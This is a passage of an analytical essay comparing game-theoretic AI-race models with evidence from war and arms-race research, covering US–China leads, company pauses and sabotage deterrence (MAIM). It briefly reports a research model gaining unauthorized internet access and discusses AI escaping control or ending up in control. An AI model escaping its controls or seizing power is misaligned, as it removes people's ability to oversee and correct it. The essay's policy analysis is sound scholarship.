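| 100 | 2 | 102 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | 102 | 97 |

In both cases, the damage matters again, so a large enough catastrophe deters. For the 90% column, the threshold is (I + 0.1 × (1 − π)D) / π. For the last column, I used Tan's formula for safety, π = 1 − e^(−λt), where t is years of research and λ is the rate at which research improves safety. With λ at 0.1 a year, one more year raises π from 0.50 to about 0.55.

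So damage has no effect on deployment only if the rival is certain to deploy and its AI would be exactly as dangerous. Tan defends this result by arguing that once a race is under way, the other side accelerates by default. If the rival is nearly certain to deploy, the result nearly holds. With a 99.9% chance that the rival deploys, damage of 1,000 raises the threshold only from 2 to 3. A forecaster using this model therefore needs to know how much one government's restraint changes what the other does, which is also the main question in the stag hunt.

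Tan relaxes the assumption of equal risk differently, by letting a government believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its AI is five percentage points safer and D is 100, the threshold drops from 2 to −8, so it would deploy an AI worth nothing just to stop its rival from going first. If it thinks the rival's AI is five points safer, the threshold rises to 12. If each government thinks its own AI is safer, both would hurry to deploy.

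Tan's remedies work by changing the payoffs. One is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To make states as cautious as a planner who counted the harm to both sides, the deposit would have to be 2D, or 200 if D is 100. Tan accepts that no state could post twice the damage from global ruin, and suggests the deposit mainly for smaller disasters. In the formula, a state loses the deposit only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. If it lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as the proposed rule requires, 100 would be enough in this example.

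The other remedy is to share the prize. With the same numbers, the loser would have to get about 49.5% of AGI's value, an almost equal split. That looks much like a settlement inside the bargaining range, and it faces a commitment problem.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that people survive, won't slow the race, because it only raises estimates of D. This prediction fails along with the assumption about waiting. After a serious accident, each government might think the other more likely to hold back, which would greatly raise the threshold.

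As evidence, Tan points out that the US–China race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about the risk. The model predicts this, but so would a model in which the two governments didn't believe the warnings. To tell the two models apart, we would need to know what the governments thought the risk was.

### When does a pause pay?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for restraint. It calculates how bad losing control of superintelligence must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. In its model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. Both sides lose C in a catastrophe.

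Each state either races or pauses. Racing is faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control. Pausing is perfectly safe. One state may have a lead. A variable, σ, represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The greater this uncertainty, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins.

For two equally capable states, write r for the risk from racing (0.15) and B for r/σ. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when C is above

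W(1 − e^(−B)) / 2r − 1

If the rival races, a state should still pause when C is above

(1 − r)W(e^B − 1) / 2r − 1

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world. Above the higher threshold, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. I calculated the table from these formulas, starting with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 and changing one input at a time.

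| Equally capable states | Pause if the rival pauses: C above | Pause even if the rival races: C above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the starting case, a mutual pause is stable if losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence could cause human extinction would probably put the ratio well above this. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts this threshold at 5.7 times for the same 15% risk.

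The gap arises mainly because the two models define "pause" differently. In the forum post's game, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that pause keep developing it slowly and safely until one wins, so each still has an even chance. This makes pausing much more attractive. The model also assumes that a pause would eliminate the risk, which is a lot to expect from a pause of any realistic length.

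In the last row of the table, raising the risk from 15% to 30% moves the threshold from 8.9 to 21.3, even though a higher risk should make a state more willing to pause on its own. This happens because the same input sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. Doubling the risk also doubles the speed boost, so a state that pauses alone falls further behind. In reality, a reckless programme might be dangerous without being much faster, and separate inputs for risk and speed would give different thresholds.

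Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has little to gain by rushing, and the laggard races because that is its best chance. The weaker state takes the risk, like Stafford and colleagues' frustrated laggard. Above 3.6, both pause.

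Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, and that this would move the world towards a stable pause. They cite expert statements, new AI safety institutes, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. They also cite polls, including a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

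This is weak evidence about C. The cited polls asked different questions and mostly surveyed Americans, so they don't show a trend, and there is no comparable evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Government policy has also moved in the other direction, for example when President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI safety in January 2025. C is also relative to the value of a safe win, so it would stay the same if a government became twice as worried about losing control and twice as excited about winning.

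### Which inputs did anyone measure?

The table lists where each model's inputs come from and how it uses past cases.

| Model | Inputs with data behind them | Main assumed inputs | Use of past cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stafford and colleagues | None | Hostility, disaster risks, speed of learning | Historical examples, such as the first nuclear test |
| Stafford and Trager | None | Size of the lead, benefit of each discovery, cost of accidents | Case study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
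| Abraham and colleagues | None | Payoffs for first and second place, effect of accelerating, shared cost | Arms control treaties as analogies |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | None | Value of winning and losing, cost of doom | Nuclear weapons as an analogy |
| Root | None for AGI itself, whose effects lie in the future | Payoffs from AGI, effects of wonder weapons | Nuclear weapons as an analogy |
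| Tan | None | Value of AGI, damage, safety, a rival that always deploys | Theoretical contrast with nuclear deterrence |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% risk from racing, based on surveys | Winner's advantage, technological uncertainty, perfectly safe pause | None |

The 15% is a judgment based on researchers' opinions. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Almost any figure from 5% to 30% would therefore be as defensible, and the thresholds in the previous table change considerably over that range.

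Abraham and colleagues quote an estimate that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world economy, but they don't use it in their equations. It would be hard to use because the model needs the difference in value between coming first and coming second, which a worldwide estimate doesn't measure. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who challenge the idea that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the loser could copy the technology within a year or two, coming second might be little worse than coming first, and the case for racing would be much weaker in all of these models.

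The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only past case with its own study, and past races otherwise serve mostly as analogies or illustrations. Modellers could also use them to test their models. For example, the inputs to Abraham and colleagues' game have rough counterparts in the race for the hydrogen bomb, and historians know a good deal about how each government judged its rival's progress. A researcher could estimate the inputs from what officials wrote at the time and check whether the model correctly predicts restraint or acceleration. One race would prove little, but ten or twenty would start to show whether these models do better than always predicting a race.

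Until someone does this, the forecast depends heavily on the modeller's own judgment. Suppose an analyst using the forum post's game thinks that the risk of doom is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30%. If doom is twice as bad as winning is good, the game is certainly a prisoner's dilemma. The chance that it is one falls to 33% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 11% if doom is 29 times as bad.

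## Which findings about war models carry over to AI race models?

The warnings from the war record carry over to AI race models better than the predictions do. Counts of resources predicted winners poorly, and a game-theoretic model that fit Europe failed in other regions. Both problems look at least as serious for AI. The finding that recent conduct is the best predictor carries over only in part, because no AI race between states has finished. Results that assume one government makes the decision, or that two sides divide a fixed prize, mostly don't carry over.

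| Finding from the war record | Does it apply to an AI race? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capability ratio barely predicts who wins | Yes | Computing power, test scores and months of lead give different answers |
| Hidden information makes rivals misjudge each other | Yes | Companies keep their strongest models private |
| Treating a state as one decision-maker is a workable shortcut | Mostly not | Companies set much of the pace |
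| A game that fits some cases can fail in others | Yes | Nobody has shown which game the two states are playing |
| Recent conduct predicts best | In part | The lead changes slowly, but no race has ended |
| Disputes escalate more often after arms races | In part | The result depends on what counts as an arms race |
| Higher costs make fighting rarer | In part | An accident can hurt a state that held back |

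### How far ahead is the United States?

War researchers usually measure power with the capability ratio, which Carroll and Kenkel found predicts dispute outcomes barely better than guessing. The nearest equivalent for AI is a count of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks and estimates the computing power used to train it.

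By one set of figures, training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that November, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. If these were two states' military resources, Grok 4's side would have a capability ratio of 0.99. Yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 with about an eighth of Grok 4's computing power.

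Epoch AI labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot had four extra months to use better methods. Still, 120 times the computing power came with a lead of just over two points. In 2026, Epoch AI found that an eight-point gap corresponded to about four months.

Computing power matters more when people start using a model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A state with an equally good model but less computing power can run fewer copies of it, so test scores may understate the American advantage.

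Analysts more often express the lead in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. For each open model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

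Even for this one model, the lag depends on which date is used. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), a lag of 52 days. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that.

Other estimates of the lag are longer, mainly because they measure something else. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they can see.

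| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
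| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, models up to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023, general index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Only the last row compares the two countries directly, and it leaves out every model released in 2026. The other rows compare open models with closed ones. That is a fair substitute for comparing China with the United States as long as the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but it ignores any stronger Chinese model that isn't open. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, so an American company can trail a Chinese one.

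The gap can also look small in points. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index at its launch, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 for the next three American models. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the strongest open model on cybersecurity at its release and still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones.

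It's also unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of task they can complete and puts open models about 4.4 months behind. In its data, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. But the lag at launch has not fallen steadily. Raschka puts it at 71, 130, 95 and 64 days for four leading open models from 2024 to late 2026.

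A race model needs P, the chance of finishing first, which can't be calculated from a lead in months alone. Suppose the gap between the two sides' finishing dates follows a bell curve centred on the current lead.

| Current lead | Leader's chance of finishing first if the standard deviation is 6 months | If it is 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 69% | 60% |
| 7 months | 88% | 72% |

Choosing between two reasonable estimates of the lead therefore moves P by 12 to 19 points, and uncertainty about how bumpy progress will be matters about as much. In the war models, errors of a few points could change a prediction from peace to war.

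The argument that rivals fight because they judge their chances differently also carries over, since governments face the same problem. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A government also might not know that its rival had already compromised its systems through cyberattacks. Both sides could then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

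### Who sets the pace?

A government that goes to war orders its own army to fight, so modeling the state as one decision-maker is reasonable, if crude. In AI, the closest thing to a decision to rush or hold back is usually a company's choice of when to train its next model.

American companies made several such choices in 2026. OpenAI wrote in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Neither company had a deal for Chinese developers to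 slow down too.

So the strict claim that nobody slows down is false, at least for companies, which would never pause alone if they were playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The size of the delays matters more. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of Raschka's 93-day gap, and Anthropic's delay is nearly half of that gap. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Concessions that small are easily consistent with a model in which companies benefit from racing.

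The pauses also fit Roussel and colleagues' result that a state well ahead may pause because it has little to gain by rushing. They fit less well with Tan's prediction that a survivable accident won't slow a race, since OpenAI stopped after a fairly minor one. But Tan's prediction is about states, and 11 days is a short pause.

OpenAI's pause also points to a kind of harm that the race models leave out. In those models, both sides share the damage from an accident, but a company whose model escapes its controls may also face lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, whatever its rivals do. That risk gives it a reason to be careful even when the race otherwise rewards rushing. It explains Anthropic's delay less well, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

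Neither the American nor the Chinese government has ordered a general slowdown. President Trump played down calls for one in September 2026, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, and it lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

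If the United States were a single player bent on winning, Nvidia's chip sales to China would be hard to explain, because they help a rival catch up. They are easier to explain if Nvidia wants customers, security officials want restrictions, and the White House wants both growth and victory. The sales could also be a deliberate strategy, for instance to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that the US government has not raced consistently.

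Treating a state as one player also hides how restraint can fail within it. Suppose three American companies could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. All three would then hold back only 51% of the time. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious actor determines the outcome. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. A government could change these odds by regulating its companies, so its willingness to regulate may predict the state's conduct better than its view of its rival does.

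### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Public evidence suggests that China isn't racing the United States to superintelligence, though there is less of it than the number of papers implies. Rendall and colleagues argue that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to win such a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concluded that the story of a race comes almost entirely from people and organizations linked to the United States. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race.

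*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists other signs that no race is under way. Governments invest little in the most advanced systems, talented staff still move between companies and countries, and developers release the weights of many leading models. Two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper also wrote this one, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so they are closer to one assessment than to two independent ones.

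Some signs have more than one explanation. Releasing a model's weights looks odd for a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage, but it made business sense for Moonshot because other companies could then run Kimi K3 on their own computers. A company that is behind may also give its model away to weaken a leader that charges for access. Krywko reports that Moonshot didn't respond to questions.

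Public statements are weak evidence about secret plans, and Rendall and colleagues limit their conclusion to what China does in public. They also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A state could also begin racing later. Both papers warn that American talk of a race may persuade Chinese leaders that they have to join one.

Tan's result that a worse catastrophe deters neither government holds only if each is almost certain that the other will deploy. The public evidence doesn't support that much certainty, but a government that was that certain anyway would act as the model predicts.

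### Choosing the right game

When the game in *War and Reason* failed in two regions, Bennett and Stam inferred that leaders there had different preferences, although those leaders may have been playing a different game. A commenter on Duck of Minerva pointed out that two actors with the same preferences may behave differently because they face different constraints, and that two actors with different preferences may make the same choice.

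Moonshot's decision to release its weights shows how analysts could make the same mistake about AI. An analyst who assumes that China is racing to superintelligence might infer from the release that Chinese leaders care less about winning. But the company could want a lead as much as any American company and release its weights because it is short of computing power. Or it may be competing for market share, and giving away a model is a normal way to do that. All three explanations fit the release, so an analyst can't use the race model alone to tell which is right.

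Modellers can also turn one game into another by slightly changing the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the usual prisoner's dilemma, then revise it because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else.

| One state's payoff | Usual view | Revised view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

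They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the revised version. It is no longer strictly dominant, because racing alone now has no higher payoff than mutual restraint, but it is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices have a payoff of 3. If the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and holding back has a payoff of 0. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race.

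Restraint is a sensible choice only if the payoff from racing alone is less than 3. At 2.9, a government would have to be at least 91% sure that its rival would hold back, and at 2, only 50% sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying much on the numbers beyond their order. But order alone doesn't distinguish 2.9 from 2, so a ranking of outcomes can identify a stag hunt without showing how much trust restraint requires.

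Besides using this table, they argue that a government that refrains from racing makes its rival less likely to race, and that deterrence and cooperation can lower the odds of a race further. The war record suggests testing whether a game is the right one before testing its predictions. A researcher could write down what each candidate game implies about chip sales, published models and pauses, then check which game fits later conduct.

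### What can past behaviour predict?

The record of recent conflict was the best guide to forecasting war. No AI race has finished, so there is no such record for AI races, but forecasting from past records still works for the parts of the contest that repeat.

A race model that predicts a change should have to beat simple rules that assume past patterns will continue. Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI, and an American model still led on Raschka's measure in December 2026. A forecaster would have done well by always expecting the next leading model to be American, or by expecting the leading open models to launch two to six months behind. But a forecaster who followed these rules would miss the exception that would matter most, just as one who always predicts peace misses every war.

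A short record shows very little about the risk of an event that hasn't happened. No state gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI between 2023 and 2026. Those four years rule out an annual risk above about 53% at 95% confidence, but they are consistent with almost any lower risk.

A forecaster could borrow a base rate from similar contests, but the rate depends on which contests count as similar. Nearly 80% of the countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, while three-quarters of the rivalries in Graham Allison's study ended in war. Neither group fits well, because most countries that could build nuclear weapons weren't competing for world leadership, and Allison's cases involve war rather than technology. Counting only the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945 gives a rate of restraint of zero, since both built atomic bombs and then hydrogen bombs, but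 that rate comes from a single rivalry.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Research on arms races, the apparent precedent for an AI race, mainly shows how much the findings depend on definitions. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each state's military spending was growing by fitting a smooth curve to it, then multiplied the two sides' growth rates. He took a high product to mean that both were building up quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

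Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed how Wallace had coded disputes and built his arms race index, and the link between arms races and war largely disappeared. Only 25% of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars occurred without one. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The relationship was positive and statistically significant in every combination, though much weaker than Wallace had found. Removing controversial pairs of states from the world wars made little difference.

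| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Critics raised two main objections to Wallace's result. First, multiplying growth rates can hide a one-sided build-up. Two states whose spending grows by 10% a year score 100, the same as a pair in which one state's spending grows by 25% and the other's by 4%. Second, he counted many pairs of states in the two world wars as separate wars, so a few decisions produced much of the evidence.

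Diehl's finding is weaker evidence against a link than it first appears. It rests on only 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, so the true rate of escalation could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, which includes Sample's 26%. Together, the later studies suggest that disputes escalate to war perhaps two or three times as often after an arms race, but that most of those disputes still end without war. In the test shown in the table, 17 of the wars in Sample's data, more than half, began without a preceding arms race.

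Whether arms races cause any of these wars is a separate question. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if hostile states arm quickly and fight often without the arming leading to the fighting. Diehl and others later argued for studying arms races within long rivalries, which would allow a fairer comparison between hostile pairs of states that armed and those that didn't.

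To add the United States and China to such a dataset, an analyst has to decide what counts as an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if its main aim in developing AI is to reach artificial general intelligence before others, and they find no race by that definition. A measure like Wallace's, based on growth in spending, would probably show one, since companies in both countries are investing heavily. But it wouldn't separate what companies spend to win customers from what a government spends to beat a rival. A measure based on official statements would show the United States racing alone.

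The same pair of states in the same year could therefore count as a race, a one-sided race or no race, depending on the definition. If analysts choose the definition after learning how the contest ended, they can find a link as strong as Wallace's or no link at all. They should fix the definition in advance and record whether each side is building up, instead of multiplying the two rates.

The arms race studies examine whether a dispute that has already begun becomes a war. At most, they suggest that a crisis between the United States and China, over Taiwan for instance, might be more likely to become a war during an AI race. They don't show who would win the race or whether either side would cut corners on safety. Even for a crisis, Sample's rates may not carry over, because they come largely from disputes before nuclear weapons made war between major powers far more destructive.

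### What has no counterpart in the war data?

One difference is that the technology itself could harm both sides. In the bargaining model, a state can usually avoid most of the losses from war by giving way. In an AI race, a state that gives way may still suffer if its rival loses control of the system it builds. Rendall and colleagues add that there might be no human winner, because the AI could end up in control.

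The effect on bargaining is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose two states race for a prize worth 1, which A wins with probability p, and the race has a probability r of ending in a disaster that costs each side C. Racing is then worth:

A: (1 − r)p − rC

B: (1 − r)(1 − p) − rC

The two states' expected payoffs from racing add up to 1 − r − 2rC, so the divisions of the prize that both prefer to racing cover a range of width r(1 + 2C). If the risk of disaster is 15% (r = 0.15) and disaster is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2), the width is 0.75, compared with 0.20 in the war example with costs of 0.10 on each side.

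If both governments believed those numbers, they should find a deal more easily than two states on the brink of war. If they failed, it would more likely be because they couldn't check or enforce the deal. But if they put the risk at 1%, the range would shrink to 0.05. We can't measure such a belief from the war record, because preparing for war does not in itself expose both sides to a comparable risk.

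The finding that higher costs of fighting make conflict rarer carries over only in part. In the laboratory games on preventive war, a player who accepted an offer avoided those costs. A government that holds back in an AI race avoids the risk of disaster only if its restraint also makes its rival less likely to go ahead.

Another difference is that the two sides don't have to divide everything that AI produces. Two states can't both hold the same piece of land, but both can use the same medicine or software. When Moonshot releases a model's weights, people in the United States can run it too. The advantages of closed models may also spread to rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, and that AI companies can't yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models.

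Countries have less reason to race if copying and trade spread the benefits of AI. In Abraham and colleagues' game, where first place is worth 10 and second place 2, a country gains 1.6 by accelerating while its rival holds back. If copying and trade raised the value of second place to 6, the gain would fall to 0.8. With a shared cost of 1, this would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which mutual restraint is stable. Military or political control over others is more like territory, so the war models suit that part of the prize better.

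The last big difference is how fast power can shift. In the bargaining model, only very fast shifts lead to preventive war, and the war record contains few of them. War researchers also record power only once a year, while Epoch AI's estimates of the American lead have ranged from 4 to 14 months in only three years. If AI systems began to speed up their own development, one state's advantage might grow large within a single year of data.

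Such a jump has been forecast but not yet observed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that it would produce a lasting lead, including theft, copying and the difficulty of controlling AI that improves so quickly. The war data can't settle the question, because they cover no technology that helps design its successor.

### Are race models meant to forecast?

Race modellers can reasonably reply to much of this that many of them don't claim to predict what the United States and China will do. Root offers his games as a way to formalize some of the strategic dynamics on the path to artificial general intelligence, and hopes they will help decision-makers understand the risks and possible routes to cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their tables only to rank outcomes. A model can serve these purposes without a measured value of P. It can show, for instance, that mutual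 restraint needs verification, or that a government's belief about its rival may matter more than the size of the disaster.

Laboratory games on preventive war partly support this view, because the theory correctly predicted the direction of most effects, even though its yes-or-no forecasts did badly.

The defence holds only while people use the model for that purpose. Someone who says that racing is the dominant strategy and that a treaty is therefore hopeless is forecasting what governments will do. Tan predicts that a survivable accident won't slow the race, while Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of losing control will move the world towards a stable pause. These are also forecasts, though they point in opposite directions, and what governments later do can count against either. A modeller who doesn't want to make such forecasts should say how the conclusion changes when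 the rival is a group of companies, when second place is worth more, or when one side isn't racing at all.

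## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

Bargaining theory predicts that a state that expects to lose an AI race may attack the likely winner before it finishes. This forecast is more specific than most of what the race models offer. Root's game allows for pre-emptive strikes, but most race models let governments choose only how fast or how safely to build. The forecast follows from the theory if leaders hold several beliefs at once, and there is little sign so far that American or Chinese leaders hold them. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. States have seldom attacked one outside an ongoing war, and they have never done so when the target already had nuclear weapons.

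### The case for striking first

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If they hold, the Chinese or Russian government would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and would have to act before the project finished because afterwards it couldn't.

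They add that the advantage can be decisive only under demanding conditions. Superintelligence would have to bring a large, sudden gain in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it would have to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The conditions that would make the race worth winning for military reasons are therefore the same ones that would give a rival the most reason to strike.

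In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney reaches a similar conclusion from Fearon's 1995 article. He thinks a state that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. With that advantage, it could break any treaty it had signed, because nobody could punish it. The danger for Delaney is that the leader cannot make a binding promise. If it could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other states alone, accepting its lead would be far better than risking nuclear war. He also expects private information to add to the danger, since satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what its computers are running.

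In the earlier example of two evenly matched states in Fearon's model, the declining state launched a preventive attack only if the damage it suffered from war was less than 40% of the whole future stake, however certain it was to lose later. A full nuclear war would do far more damage than that. So the model doesn't predict an attack on a nuclear power unless the attacker thinks the war will stay small.

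Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack, because it could bet that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on AI facilities wouldn't provoke nuclear retaliation from a victim that also wants to avoid nuclear war. They also argue that racing would not carry a significant risk of war if the rival doesn't grasp what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win. The last condition may matter most at present. On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind, and a government that thinks it can catch up is better off continuing to race than attacking.

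### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could deter governments from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each government would hold back because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. Governments would support this arrangement by communicating, verifying each other's activities and building data centres away from cities. The proposal also includes keeping advanced chips from spreading and staying competitive in AI.

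In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out a flaw in the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to attack first.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, and two colleagues made several other objections in an earlier essay. They doubted that the threat was credible, because neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that either side would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and saw no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block the attack. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that supports limits on AI development, raises similar doubts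 about red lines and about whether sabotage could stop progress.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a rival's progress in AI is hard to observe. Governments can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the Chinese company had built it with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and it happens in many laboratories at once. Spying closely enough to monitor a rival also makes it possible to steal its secrets, so each side would treat such spying as hostile.

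The rarity of real dashes makes the problem worse. Suppose the rival has a 2% chance of making a dash in any year. Intelligence agencies detect 80% of real dashes and wrongly report one in 10% of the other years. A report would then be right only 14% of the time, because 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) = 0.14. A government that attacked on every report would attack about once in nine years, usually by mistake. If the threat of attack deterred every dash, every report would be false.

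In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the RAND critics published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that the threat is self-defence because the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act. They add that military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This is a fair answer on credibility if the sabotage is covert and small, but it is less convincing in the most important case, where covert sabotage has failed and a government must decide whether to bomb a nuclear power.

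Delaney takes the danger of war seriously, but he doesn't think MAIM would work either. He and Wildeford argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that deterring AI projects is too different from nuclear deterrence for MAIM to succeed. These views are consistent, because a commitment problem can give states a reason to attack without giving them a stable way to deter each other.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

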